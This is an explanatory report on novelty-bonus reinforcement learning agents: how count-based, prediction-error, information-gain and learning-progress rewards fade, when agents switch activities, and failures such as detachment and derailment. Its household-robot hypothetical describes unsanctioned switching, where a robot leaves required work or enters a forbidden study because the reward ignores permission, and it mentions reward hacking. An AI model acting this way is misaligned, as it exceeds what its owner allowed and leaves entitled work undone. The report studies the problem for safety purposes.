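# How agents driven by novelty rewards switch tasks, and when switching is unsafe

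## What is a novelty bonus, and what counts as switching tasks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is often zero. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*).

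That sum is the return. Most systems count later rewards for less, multiplying each by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return when the discount factor γ is 0.9, and about 0.90 when γ is 0.99. The discount factor therefore determines how much a distant reward counts relative to a small one close by.

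Many tasks give rewards too rarely for an agent to learn by trial and error. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game of locked rooms and keys, the rewards are hundreds of steps apart even under perfect play (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018, *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*). An agent that presses buttons at random may never score, and then it has no rewards to learn from. A common remedy is a novelty bonus, an extra reward that is high in unfamiliar states and falls as the agent revisits them.

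### The combined reward

The usual way to add the bonus is a weighted sum, which *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) writes in nearly this form:

r = r_ext + β r_int

Here r_ext is the extrinsic reward, which the designer gives for the assigned task, and r_int is the intrinsic reward, which the agent's learning system computes. The designer also chooses β, the weight on r_int. When β is zero, only the task reward counts. An agent with no r_ext is a pure explorer.

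Another reading comes from Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), who in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* interpret maximising the sum of task reward and novelty bonus as maximising the task return subject to a minimum amount of exploration. On this reading, a designer who adds a bonus requires the agent to spend some time away from the task, whether or not the designer thinks of it that way.

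The component that computes reward signals is inside the robot for both extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, so the names are misleading in suggesting a difference of location. Barto (2012), who makes this observation in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that the two kinds lie on a continuum. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, take a more useful test for this report from earlier work by Oudeyer and Kaplan, under which a reward is extrinsic if it comes from a fixed function that ignores the agent's past experience. A household robot that earns one point per plate loaded into the dishwasher earns the same point for the thousandth plate as for the first. Its reward for looking into a cupboard falls as it looks there more often, and this difference is what leads it to switch tasks.

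### The families of intrinsic reward

Surveys sort these rewards differently. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists one earlier survey that sorts them into surprise, novelty and skill learning, another that uses prediction error, novelty and information gain, and others that use two categories. Murphy's two categories are rewards for learning about the environment and rewards for mastering goals and skills. The bonuses below all belong to the first. They differ most in whether they necessarily run out as the agent gains experience.

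Count-based bonuses are the simplest. The learning system keeps a tally n of visits to each state and gives a bonus of β/√n. With β = 1, the robot gets a bonus of 1 for its first look into the pantry, 0.5 for the fourth and 0.1 for the hundredth. Some systems use 1/n instead, which reduces the bonus for the hundredth look to 0.01. A tally can only rise, so the bonus shrinks each time the agent revisits a state. But a robot with a camera hardly ever receives the same image twice, so a plain tally for each image would stay at one. Designers therefore use pseudo-counts, which come from a statistical model of past observations and let similar views share a tally. How fast the pantry's bonus shrinks then depends on which views the model treats as similar.

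A prediction-error bonus pays for wrong forecasts. The agent trains a model f that predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and action a, and the reward grows with the size of the miss:

r_int = ½‖f(s, a) − s′‖

When the robot first turns on a kitchen tap, its model fails to predict running water, so the bonus is large. After dozens of tries, the prediction is good and the bonus is small. But this reward does not always fade. Murphy shows why with a closely related reward, −log q(s′|s, a), where q is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Once the model is perfect, the average reward equals the randomness left in the environment. A fair coin toss always gives a reward of −log₂(½) = 1 bit, however many tosses the agent has seen. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) finds the same effect in a small simulated alarm with a changing display, where the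 surprise reward favours keeping the display active for randomness the agent already knows about. This is the noisy TV problem, discussed in its own section below.

Burda and colleagues identify four possible causes of prediction error. The model may have been trained on too few similar examples; the outcome may be random; the model may lack necessary information or be too simple to predict the outcome; or training may have failed to find the best model available. Only the first is novelty, but a bonus based on prediction error alone rewards the agent for all four.

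Their own method, random network distillation, sets a prediction problem with no randomness in it. It works as follows.

1. The designer creates a neural network with random weights and freezes it. This target network turns any observation into a list of numbers. The numbers mean nothing, but the same observation always gives the same list.
2. A second network, the predictor, receives the same observations and learns to output the same lists.
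3. The predictor trains only on observations that the agent has collected.
4. The bonus for an observation is the squared difference between the two outputs.

The predictor learns to match the target on familiar observations but not on unfamiliar ones. If the robot has seen the kitchen ten thousand times and has never seen the cellar, it gets almost no bonus in the kitchen and a large one in the cellar. Burda and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits by training predictors on many zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit. The error on new images of that other digit fell as its share of the training set grew. This suggests that ordinary training does not teach the predictor to copy the target on every possible input, which would remove the bonus even in places the agent has never been. But the experiment covers only one small dataset, so it does not prove this. In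 practice the bonus tends to fade in familiar places, though it may never reach zero because the fourth cause of error, imperfect training, remains.

Information gain does come with a proof. Here the agent holds a probability distribution over hypotheses θ about how its environment works, and the reward is the drop in uncertainty (entropy, written H) that an observation brings:

r_int = H(θ before) − H(θ after)

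Suppose a wall switch controls one of two lamps, and the robot thinks each lamp is equally likely. The robot earns 1 bit for the first press, which shows it which lamp the switch controls, and nothing for the next. It earns nothing for even the first toss of a coin it already knows is fair, because the result doesn't change its beliefs about the coin.

Caron and colleagues prove that this reward converges to zero as data accumulate, provided that the agent's initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. For one standard statistical model, they derive a rate of n^(−1/(2 + d/α)), where n is the amount of data, d is the number of dimensions of the state and action together, and α measures how smoothly the environment behaves. The reward can therefore fade very slowly. With d = 2 and α = 1 it shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. A count bonus of 1/√n halves with four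 times as many visits, although Caron and colleagues warn that the two rates rest on different assumptions. Calculating the reward exactly also takes too much computation for large networks, so a practical system may train several models side by side and use their disagreement as the reward.

The last family, learning progress, pays for improvement. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) writes it as the gain in the model's forecast of an event after the model has learned from that event:

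r_int = log p(s′|s, a, θ_new) − log p(s′|s, a, θ_old)

When the bonus rewards learning progress, a robot learning to fold towels earns little while its predictions stay poor, a lot while they improve quickly, and little again once it has mastered the task. Random static earns almost nothing throughout, because watching it longer doesn't improve the predictions. The bonus for towels can return if the network forgets how they behave, because relearning improves its predictions again. Burda and colleagues favor the simpler method partly because they consider measures of learning progress computationally demanding and hard to scale.

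### Saturation, and bonuses that reset

An activity has reached saturation when it yields almost no further intrinsic reward. Saturation depends on the agent's history as much as on the activity, so a cellar that is saturated for one robot can still be novel to a new one. Saturation doesn't change the extrinsic reward. A kitchen that no longer yields a novelty bonus can still hold twenty plates worth a point each.

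Burda and colleagues saw the effect of saturation when they trained agents on the game Montezuma's Revenge using only the bonus, which stayed active throughout training, with no access to the score. The agents still scored points for a while, because keys and doors lead to new rooms. Their best scores came when they interacted with objects. The scores did not stay consistently high, which Burda and colleagues attribute to the agents having no incentive to continue an interaction once it had become repetitive.

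How long saturation lasts depends on the bonus's memory. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) distinguishes global bonuses, which compare a state with everything the agent has experienced, from episodic ones, which compare it only with the current episode. An episode is one run from a starting point to an end, such as a single game. In *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018), for instance, the agent starts each episode with an empty memory and judges novelty against what it has stored since.

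Global and episodic bonuses behave differently over a long training run. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) tracked both on four tasks from MiniHack, a set of small dungeon-game environments. The global (lifetime) bonus fell markedly over training, while the episodic bonus rose for a time as the policy learned to collect it. A lifetime bonus rewards the household robot for exploring the cellar once, whereas an episodic bonus rewards it every evening if each evening is a new episode, for as long as the bonus is in force.

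Burda and colleagues also use the terms "episodic" and "non-episodic", but they apply them to the return, which is the agent's sum of future intrinsic reward. An episodic return stops at "game over", while a non-episodic return continues into the next game. Their bonus has a lifelong memory in both cases.

### Sanctioned and unsanctioned switches

Suppose the owner tells the robot to load the dishwasher and then wipe the counters. It may go to its charger when the battery runs low, and it may tidy the hall once the counters are clean. It must stay out of the study.

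A task switch is a sustained move from one activity to another, as when the robot puts down the plates and spends twenty minutes on the drawers. A glance into an open drawer on the way to the sink is only a single exploratory action. Even a long detour is not always a task switch. Murphy describes an exploration method in which the agent occasionally picks a random action and repeats it for many steps. A robot that rolls down the corridor for this reason has not taken up a new activity, and it goes back to its plates when the repetition ends.

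Going to the charger when the battery is low is a sanctioned switch. A switch is unsanctioned if the operator has not permitted it, and there are two kinds. The robot may leave required work, for example by going down to the cellar to open boxes while half the plates are still on the table. Or it may start a forbidden activity, for example by going into the study after it finishes the dishes and the counters. A measure of task performance would not detect the second kind, because the robot has finished its work.

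The combined reward has no term for permission. Unless the designer adds a penalty to r_ext for entering the study, or keeps the robot out by some other means such as a locked door, going there may maximise r. In that case, the robot can end up somewhere it should not be even though the learning algorithm is working correctly. This may or may not cause harm.

"Unsanctioned task switching" has no established literature, so the evidence comes from work on exploration, where the bonuses originated, and on reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what the designer intended. Research on safe exploration adds some evidence about how to keep a learning agent from causing damage while it tries things out, and research on goal drift adds some about agents that gradually depart from the goal they were given. None of this work closely matches the case of the robot in the study. Exploration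 research in particular tends to treat wandering as wasted effort. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, for example, describes an agent that keeps changing television channels as perhaps curious, but unproductive for the task. That view is reasonable in a simulated maze, where there is no owner to object and nothing to break.

### Bonus in training, bonus in deployment

During training, an algorithm adjusts the policy in response to reward, and the policy then does its job in deployment. Most experiments on novelty bonuses concern training, so applying their results to a working robot requires checking which parts of the system are still running.

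If the robot keeps learning in the house with the bonus switched on, the bonus for each room shrinks as the room becomes familiar, and the robot moves on to new ones. The same happens with a robot that plans ahead and scores its candidate plans by the combined reward. If the manufacturer has frozen the policy and removed the bonus, the robot no longer computes novelty, so a move to the cellar must have some other cause.

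Training itself can leave such a cause in the policy. Caron and colleagues warn that a persistent intrinsic reward may bias the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. They allow the weight on the bonus to shrink during training, and they prove that when the bonus is information gain, the value of each state under the combined reward converges to its value under the task reward alone. Policy-invariant bonuses leave the best behaviour for the task unchanged from the start, but *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* notes that two widely used episodic bonuses lack that guarantee.

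This convergence holds in the limit of unlimited data, and real training stops earlier. Suppose a robot spends most of its training with a strong bonus and learns that opening closed doors leads to reward. The designer then sets β to zero for a short final phase. Further training on r_ext will weaken the door-opening habit only where the habit reduces task reward in situations the robot encounters. If no closed door appears in that phase, or if opening one doesn't reduce task reward, training will do little to change the policy, and the habit could persist after the bonus is gone. This argument rests on how training works, not on a direct experimental demonstration in deployed robots.

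If the argument is right, a leftover habit should look different from an active bonus. A robot with a frozen policy and no memory of past evenings has no record of which boxes it has opened, so it would open the same cellar box every evening. A robot with an active lifetime bonus would work through the cellar boxes, then move to the attic as the bonus for the cellar shrank. A robot with a frozen policy and a memory of past evenings could behave in either way, so an owner who only watched the robot would find it hard to tell whether the bonus was still active.

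## When does the agent leave one activity for another?

An agent that maximises reward leaves an activity when another would give more reward. As a novelty bonus fades, the most rewarding activity changes. If the agent compares only the next reward from each activity and can switch without penalty, simple arithmetic shows when it will leave. The next two examples illustrate such an agent with made-up numbers.

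### Two switching points worked out

Suppose the household robot earns 0.05 a step for loading plates, a saturated task. The boxes in the cellar earn no task reward, but they pay a count-based bonus of β/√n on the nth visit. The first visit pays β, so the robot goes down. It stays until the bonus has fallen to r, the reward for the plates:

β/√n = r, which gives n = (β/r)²

With β = 1, the robot stays away from the plates for about 400 visits, because the bonus, β/√n, takes that long to fall to 0.05. The absence grows with the square of β, so it lasts about 100 visits with β = 0.5 and 1,600 with β = 2. If the bonus fell faster, as β/n, a robot with β = 1 would be back after 20 visits.

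This formula doesn't include the number of plates left on the table, so the robot leaves just as readily with one plate to go as with twenty. The robot also stays away longer when there are more new places to visit. If the attic and the garage each have their own tally, it makes about 1,200 visits to the three places before the plates give the highest reward again. If the owner's reward comes only when the dishwasher is full, r is zero on all the earlier steps. The novelty bonus never quite reaches zero, so a robot that looks only one step ahead then never goes back to the plates.

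The second example uses learning progress. Suppose the robot is learning to fold towels and shirts, and its prediction error starts at 1 for both. After n steps of practice, the error is e^(−n/10) for towels and e^(−n/50) for shirts. The reward is the speed at which the error falls:

towels: (1/10)e^(−n/10)
shirts: (1/50)e^(−n/50)

At first, practising on towels gives a reward of 0.1 and practising on shirts gives 0.02, so the robot starts with towels. It leaves when the reward for towels has also fallen to 0.02, after 10 ln 5 (about 16) steps. By then 20% of the towel error remains, so the robot hasn't finished learning to fold towels, but it leaves because progress is faster elsewhere.

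The robot still returns to the towels. As it practises on shirts, its progress there slows until towels give slightly more reward again, and from then on it spends about one step on towels for every five on shirts. Getting the towel error down to 1% takes 46 steps of towel practice, which this robot completes only after almost 200 steps in total. Its schedule reduces the two errors combined as fast as possible, which suits a robot whose job is to learn, but is much less suitable for an owner who is waiting for towels.

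### Distance, foresight and slow estimates

Most reinforcement learning agents maximise the discounted return, but in the cellar example the discount factor γ doesn't affect these switching points. The bonus can only fall, so the robot gains nothing by delaying the step with the larger bonus, whatever the value of γ.

Distance changes that. Suppose the walk between cellar and kitchen takes d steps and pays nothing, and the supply of plates is endless. Walking back delays the income from the plates by d steps, which multiplies its value by γ^d. The robot therefore stays in the cellar until the bonus has fallen to γ^d × r:

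n = (β/(γ^d r))²

With β = 1 and a walk of 20 steps, the robot stays for about 600 visits before walking back when γ is 0.99, and about 27,000 when γ is 0.9. A lower γ also makes the robot less likely to leave for a distant activity. At γ = 0.9, a robot in the kitchen would be just willing to walk 20 steps to the untouched cellar, but not 25.

Foresight also matters when an activity gives little reward at first and more later. Rewards for learning progress follow this pattern when a skill is slow to get started. A robot that compares only immediate rewards would give up on such a skill early, while one that values future rewards could keep practicing if it had some reason to expect them to increase.

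A real agent has another difficulty, which is that it has to estimate what each activity will pay. A common method keeps a running estimate V and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new reward:

V ← V + α(reward − V)

While the bonus is falling, V stays above it, so the agent leaves late. In the cellar example, the delay is about ten visits when α is 0.1 and more than a hundred when α is 0.01. The problem is worse for estimates of learning progress, because progress is a difference between two error levels and the agent needs a fair number of observations to measure each.

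### Measuring progress within one activity

An agent can also go wrong by comparing errors from different activities. Some early curious robots measured progress as the drop in prediction error from one moment to the next, even if they had switched activities in between. *The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) describes how such a robot would behave in front of a television that shows only static. The robot predicts the static badly, but when it closes its eyes it sees only darkness, which it predicts perfectly. Its error drops sharply each time it closes its eyes, so it earns rewards by opening and closing them without learning anything.

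Ordinary activities can produce the same effect. If the household robot's error is 0.8 on towels and 0.1 on watching a bare wall, moving from the towels to the wall looks like progress of 0.7. That may be far more than the robot could earn by getting better at towels. The robot is then rewarded for the switch itself, so it has a reason to keep switching.

Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity (IAC) avoids this by comparing the current error only with past errors in similar situations. *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) gives the fullest account of it. The robot starts with no list of activities, so the system has to build one as it goes.

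1. The robot stores each experience as an example, which records what its sensors read, which action it took and what its sensors read next.
2. At first, all the examples belong to one region. When a region holds too many of them (more than 50 in the 2004 version), the system splits it in two. It considers cuts along each sensor reading and motor setting, and it picks the cut that makes the outcomes on each side as similar to one another as possible.
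3. Each region has its own predictor, which learns only from the examples in that region. In these experiments the predictor simply finds the most similar stored example and copies its outcome.
4. After each action, the system adds the squared prediction error to the region's list. It averages roughly the last 25 errors and compares the result with the same average 15 entries earlier. The drop between the two is the region's learning progress.
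5. To choose its next action, the robot draws up a set of candidates, finds the region that each one falls into, and takes the action whose region has shown the most recent progress. Some of the time it acts at random instead.

Oudeyer and colleagues first state the robot's aim as maximising a discounted return, but for their experiments they simplify it so that the robot considers only the next reward. IAC therefore works much like the second example above, except that the robot has to measure its progress and discover its own activities.

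A region's list gets a new entry only when the robot acts in that region, so the progress estimate for a neglected region does not change. Without random actions, the robot might never find out that an activity it had passed over had become worth learning. The 2007 paper gives the share of random actions as 35% in its general description and 15% in its account of a simulated robot.

That simulated robot had two wheels and could emit sounds, and it shared a room with a toy. Its predictors had to forecast its distance from the toy. Sounds in one band of frequencies made the toy move at random, so the distance was unpredictable. Sounds in another band made the toy jump to the robot, so the distance was always close to zero. Sounds in a third band made the toy stand still, so the distance depended on how the robot had set its wheels. The predictors could learn this relationship, but it took more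 practice.

For the first 250 steps, the IAC robot used all the sounds equally. It then concentrated on the band that made the toy jump, and after about 3,000 steps it moved to the band that made the toy stand still. From then on, it spent 85% of its actions there, and the rest were random. Over 100 simulations, it learned this harder band about 2.6 times faster than a robot that always acted at random. The random robot was ahead at first because a third of its actions fell in the harder band while the IAC robot was still concentrating on the easy one.

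The towel robot left with 20% of its error remaining, but the simulated robot stayed with the easy sounds until its error there was close to zero. The record of its regions suggests that it stayed this long partly because it had not yet identified the hard band as a separate activity. The first split separated the easy band from the other two, which left the hard band and the random band in one region, where the combined error was rising. The system split this region again only after random actions had filled it with enough examples, and it could then detect the progress in the hard band. The switching point therefore depends on how the learning system separates activities as well as on how fast each skill improves.

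### From easy activities to hard ones

Oudeyer and colleagues then put IAC on a physical robot dog, the Sony AIBO, in the Playground Experiment. The robot sat on a baby's play mat with one toy that it could bite and another that it could bash with its leg. It couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a chosen strength and angle, or crouch and bite at a chosen depth. Its three sensors detected whether an object was visible, whether something was in its mouth and whether something was swinging in front of it. It had no task and no extrinsic reward. Learning progress drove its choices throughout, with no separate deployment phase in which learning stopped.

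Each action took about a second, and the experimenters made sure that the toys had come to rest before the next one began. They recorded the share of looking, biting and bashing in the last 100 actions, where the robot was looking and how often a bite or a bash succeeded. In the run that the 2007 paper describes in detail, the robot began with a mixture of everything and then concentrated on a series of activities:

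- turning its head without biting or bashing;
- biting in all directions, mostly at nothing;
- bashing, again without looking at a particular object;
- looking around one of the toys, as it went in and out of view;
- biting the toy that could be bitten, with frequent success, in two separate periods;
- bashing the toy that could be bashed, also with frequent success.

Nobody had programmed the robot to bite or bash the right toy. The order roughly follows the number of settings the robot had to control: two for looking, three for biting and four for bashing. The earlier paper, from 2004, divides a different run into five phases with a similar progression. During some periods of the last phase, the robot directed the right action at the right toy 30 times as often as a robot acting at random.

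A run on the real robot took from several hours to nearly a day, so Oudeyer and colleagues built a computer model of the play mat from several thousand recorded actions and ran the experiment on it 200 times. The robot had a period of frequent successful biting in every simulated run and a period of frequent successful bashing in 78% of them. The full sequence, in which looking came first and both biting and bashing went from misdirected to well aimed, appeared in 34%. Oudeyer and colleagues consider this high, given how many orders were possible. In one of the other runs, well-aimed bashing came before any other focused activity. Someone who knew the reward and the toys could have predicted that the robot would generally move towards harder activities, but often not what it would do next.

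Skills on the play mat could be learned in almost any order, but in many practical tasks one skill is useless until the agent has another. *Control What You Can* (Blaes, Vlastelica Pogančić and colleagues, 2019) tested an agent in a simulated arena that contained a heavy object and a tool for moving it. The agent had to learn to move itself, then to carry the tool, before it could shift the heavy object. The arena also held an object that moved at random and another that failed to respond in half of all attempts.

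The agent repeatedly chose which of these things to try to control. The part of the system that made this choice received the following reward for attempting task i:

reward = |change in success rate on task i| + a small bonus if something surprising happened

A surprise is a prediction error well outside its usual range. Surprises matter most at the start, when the agent fails at nearly everything and its success rates don't change. If the agent accidentally bumps into the tool, the tool moves unexpectedly, and that surprise makes the tool worth trying again.

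The agent began by trying all the tasks equally. It soon spent most of its time learning to move, then turned to the tool and the unreliable object, and to the heavy object after about 3.5 million steps. Blaes and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time to find out which were responsible. In this arena, an agent that picked tasks at random instead of by learning progress still learned, but more slowly on the hard tasks. Without the surprise signal, which had led it to the tool, the agent learned only to move.

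The agent also switched activities without leaving its task. To shift the heavy object, it had to go to the tool, pick it up and carry it over. A separate planner put these steps in order, and it learned the order from experience. An observer who saw the agent turn away from the heavy object would have needed to know the plan to tell whether it had given up or gone to fetch the tool.

### Agents that linger or never settle

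Once the agent in the arena had learned everything it could, it spent most of its time on the unreliable object rather than returning to an even split. Its success rate there kept rising and falling by chance. The reward uses the size of a change and ignores its direction, so the agent was rewarded for each rise or fall as if it were learning progress. An agent can only estimate its learning progress, and the estimate can keep varying by chance after real progress has stopped.

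Linke, Ady and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Behavior via Intrinsic Reward*, examined this difficulty in a bandit problem, which involves little besides the choice of activity. At each step, the agent picks one of several options and sees a number. A separate predictor for each option estimates the average of that option's numbers. There is no extrinsic reward, no distance between the options and no point at which learning stops.

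The simplest version had four options. One always gave the same number, two gave numbers that varied randomly around zero, and one gave a number that drifted over time. A good agent would try them all, drop the constant one almost immediately and drop the two random ones once it knew their average. It would then spend most of its time on the drifting number, where there is always something new to learn.

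Linke and colleagues surveyed 14 intrinsic rewards and tested more than 50,000 combinations of reward and settings, running each 200 times. One reward is modelled on IAC and compares the average squared error in two windows of time. When the predictors learned at a fixed rate, this reward produced the right behaviour with only one window setting, which averaged errors over 1,000 steps. With that setting, the agent chose evenly among the options for the first 1,000 steps, because the reward stayed at zero until the window was full. Shorter windows mostly led the agent to choose evenly throughout or to favour the random options.

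Slowing the predictors down made the agent's choices look better, because slow learning is easier to measure. But it also made the predictions worse, when the purpose was to improve them.

A simpler reward did best once the predictors could adjust their own learning rate. It pays for the amount by which the predictor's estimate w changes:

reward = |w_new − w_old| = learning rate × |prediction error|

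For the constant number, the error and the reward both fall to zero. For the random number, the errors continue, but they are positive as often as negative, so the predictor lowers its learning rate and the reward falls too. For the drifting number, the errors tend to keep the same sign for a while, so the learning rate stays high and the agent keeps returning to it. With this reward, the average prediction error was 0.108. The imitation of IAC spread its choices almost evenly and averaged 0.124, and none of its window settings now gave the right pattern. A reward equal to the squared prediction error did worst, at 0.292.

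In a second test, the options changed roles without warning after 50,000 steps, and two of them then drifted. The agent with the simple reward found both. In a third test, with eight options, this agent again had the lowest error. With two of the other rewards, the agent nearly always chose one option whose number occasionally jumped, and neglected others that were still drifting.

Even the best combination was slow to leave the random options, because it takes a lot of data to show that a predictor's corrections are cancelling out. Some delay seems hard to avoid. An agent that waits for solid evidence of a fall in progress will sometimes stay too long, but reacting sooner means sometimes leaving because of a run of bad luck.

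This study does not fully test IAC. Its imitation of IAC has no regions, and it rewards any change in error, including an increase, whereas IAC rewards only a decrease. Linke and colleagues also say they can't know whether their approach would work in a large system, where one action may teach the agent about many things at once. But their results do establish that the switching point depends on the whole learning system, not on the reward alone. With the same reward, an agent can settle on the right activity or drift among all of them, depending on the length of a window or the speed of a predictor.

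### Switching by an explicit rule

In all the systems so far, the agent switches activities as a by-product of changing rewards. A designer can instead give the agent two modes, one for exploring and one for the task, and write a rule for moving between them. Pîslar, Szepesvari and colleagues (2021) studied such rules on seven Atari games in *When Should Agents Explore?*. In task mode, the agent took the actions it expected to earn the most extrinsic reward. In explore mode, it either acted at random or pursued only a novelty bonus from random network distillation.

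One study compared four time scales for deciding whether to explore. An agent can decide at every step, choose one mode for a whole game, or keep the same mode for the entire experiment. It can also explore for many steps within a game and then return to the task, an option researchers had studied least. Only this last pattern counts as task switching.

The rule for entering explore mode can be blind or informed. A blind rule works like a timer, for example by starting to explore after every 100 steps of play, or with a probability of 1% at each step. An informed rule watches a signal from the agent. Pîslar and colleagues used the gap between the reward that the agent had expected k steps ago and what has happened since:

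gap = |V(then) − rewards received since − γ^k V(now)|

Here V is the agent's estimate of its future extrinsic reward, and later rewards are discounted in the usual way. Suppose the household robot expected 5 points when it started on the dishes. It has since earned 1 point and now expects 2 more. Ignoring the discount, the gap is 2, which is the 5 points it first expected minus the 3 it has earned or still expects. A large gap suggests that the robot doesn't understand its situation well, so this is a reasonable time to explore.

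The size of gap that should trigger a switch varies between games and over training, so the system automatically adjusts its threshold to keep the average switching rate near a target. This saves the designer a lot of tuning. But if the agent gets better at the game and all the gaps shrink, the threshold shrinks too, and the agent keeps switching at about the same rate. Familiarity with the task therefore doesn't by itself stop the agent from exploring. In some versions, a second mechanism could lower the target rate by trying several rates and favouring those that led to higher game scores.

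Averaged over the seven games, exploring in stretches within a game beat the other three time scales. Among the agents with a novelty bonus, the step-by-step agent pursued the sum of extrinsic and intrinsic reward, so separating the two rewards in time worked better than adding them. The amount of exploration didn't predict the score well on its own, because agents that explored equally often could score very differently depending on when they explored.

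The evidence for informed rules is weaker. In the main comparison, an informed rule clearly beat the matching blind one only in Frostbite. Results also depended on whether the agent began each game in explore mode or task mode, but the better starting mode varied by game. With only three runs per game, small differences may be due to chance.

All of this concerns training, where the explore mode supplied experience to learn from. Pîslar and colleagues measured performance by running only the task policy, so their scores show how well an agent plays after learning with these switches, not how well it would do a job while still making them.

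### How people choose

The designers of these systems were often inspired by children, who lose interest in a toy once they have mastered it. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Kaushik and colleagues (2021) tested whether adults choose activities in a similar way. Their 382 participants played an online game with four families of cartoon monsters, guessing which of two foods each monster liked. In the easiest family, the answer depended on the only feature that varied. The second family had an additional, irrelevant feature, and in the third the answer depended on two features together. In the fourth, the answer was random and so couldn't be learned, but the participants didn't know this.

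After 15 compulsory rounds with each family, participants played 250 more rounds, choosing a family each time. The researchers told 196 of them to learn as much as they could for a test at the end, and the other 186 to play whatever they liked.

| Family | Share of rounds, expecting a test | Share of rounds, free to play |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Irrelevant feature added | 19.3% | 21.4% |
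| Two features together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

Ten and colleagues fitted several mathematical models to these choices. The best-fitting models included learning progress, measured as the change in a person's performance on a family. People also used their current success rate to avoid families that were too easy, which an agent that follows learning progress alone does not do.

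The group that expected a test spent more time on the random family than on any other, even though they could make no lasting progress there. One plausible reason is that people can't tell from a low success rate whether a problem is hard or impossible, and those who want to do well on a test have a reason to work on what they keep getting wrong. Being told to expect a test still helped on the whole, since 88 of the 196 people in this group mastered all three learnable families, compared with 52 of the 186 who played freely. The best learners in both groups tended to choose families of intermediate difficulty.

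The instruction changed where people spent their time, even though everyone had the same monsters and feedback. An artificial agent that follows learning progress alone has no equivalent instruction, so unless the designer puts the owner's priorities into the extrinsic reward or the switching rule, the agent will divide its time the same way whether or not anyone is waiting for the result.

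## Does it return to what it left unfinished?

The towel robot switched to shirts with 20% of its prediction error on towels remaining, but it returned once progress on shirts had slowed. Returning was easy because towels gave a reward from the first step of practice. In other cases, the agent can reach the remaining reward only by passing through states that no longer give any, and it may never return. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) call this failure detachment in *Go-Explore*.

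### How an agent loses track of a promising area

Their example is hypothetical. An agent starts every episode between two mazes and earns a novelty bonus for reaching new places.

1. The agent happens to enter the west maze, and the bonus leads it through about half of it.
2. The agent's behaviour includes some randomness, so at some point it enters the east maze instead. There is plenty of bonus there too, and it explores this maze to the end.
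3. The bonus in the east maze has now run out. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the half nearest the start has also stopped paying, so no reward leads the agent back to the point where it left off.

An unrewarded path only partly explains why an agent becomes detached from a place it hasn't finished exploring. If the discount factor γ is 0.99, a bonus of 1 that lies 50 steps away is still worth about 0.6 at the start, far more than anything in an exhausted maze. An agent that estimated this value accurately would walk back, so a detached agent must also have lost the estimate or the route.

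A neural network stores everything it learns in one set of weights, so training in the east maze can easily overwrite what the agent knew about the west one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The agent would then have to learn the western route again, this time without a bonus for each new stretch. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues conclude in *First return, then explore* (2021) that an agent that needed the bonus to find the unexplored area will probably fail to find it again.

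A replay buffer, which stores old experience for further training, could in theory keep the agent from forgetting the route back. But Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the buffer would have to be very large, and large buffers can make training unstable. Letting the novelty bonus grow back slowly might not help either, because the agent could retrace its steps, drift away and forget the route again.

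A fading bonus can also make an agent return to the same places too often. *BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) describes several corridors that share a starting point, with a bonus of 1/N for a state visited N times. The longest corridor has the largest total bonus, so the agent learns to explore it first and then moves to the second longest. As repeated visits shrink the second corridor's bonus, the first becomes relatively attractive again. By then the agent may remember only the routes into these two, so it alternates between them and neglects the rest. In a toy test with corridors of 40, 10, 30 and 10 steps, count-based agents concentrated on two of the four.

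Zhang and colleagues propose to reward only the move from familiar to less familiar states:

r_int = max(1/N(s′) − 1/N(s), 0)

If the visit counts fall steadily from 100 at the entrance of a corridor to 1 at the edge of the explored part, the rewards along the way add up to 1/1 − 1/100 = 0.99. The total is the same for 10 steps or 40, so a longer corridor earns no more reward. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents that received this bonus only on the first visit to a state in each episode solved 12 difficult tasks in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with doors and keys. The other methods scored zero on half of the tasks. But most of the 0.99 comes in the last few steps of the corridor, so the agent still has to remember how to reach those steps.

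Even an agent that forgets nothing and maximises its novelty bonus perfectly can fail to gather useful experience. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* measures exploration by how well an agent's experience can substitute for what it would have seen under other policies. It constructs a simple environment where policies that maximise count-based, prediction-error or information-gain rewards are not the best by this measure.

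### Failing on the way back

Derailment happens when the agent's own exploratory actions divert it on the way to the promising area, even though it still knows roughly how to get there and has a reason to go. Agents with a novelty bonus usually also explore in a cruder way, such as by taking a random action with a small probability at every step. They need this to discover new places, but it also operates while they travel through familiar ones.

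Suppose the way back takes 100 steps and any random action ruins the attempt. If 5% of actions are random, the agent arrives in about 0.6% of attempts. If 1% are random, it arrives in 37% of them but explores very little there. Lowering the rate during training has a similar drawback, because by the time the agent can reach a distant place reliably, the rate is too low for it to explore much.

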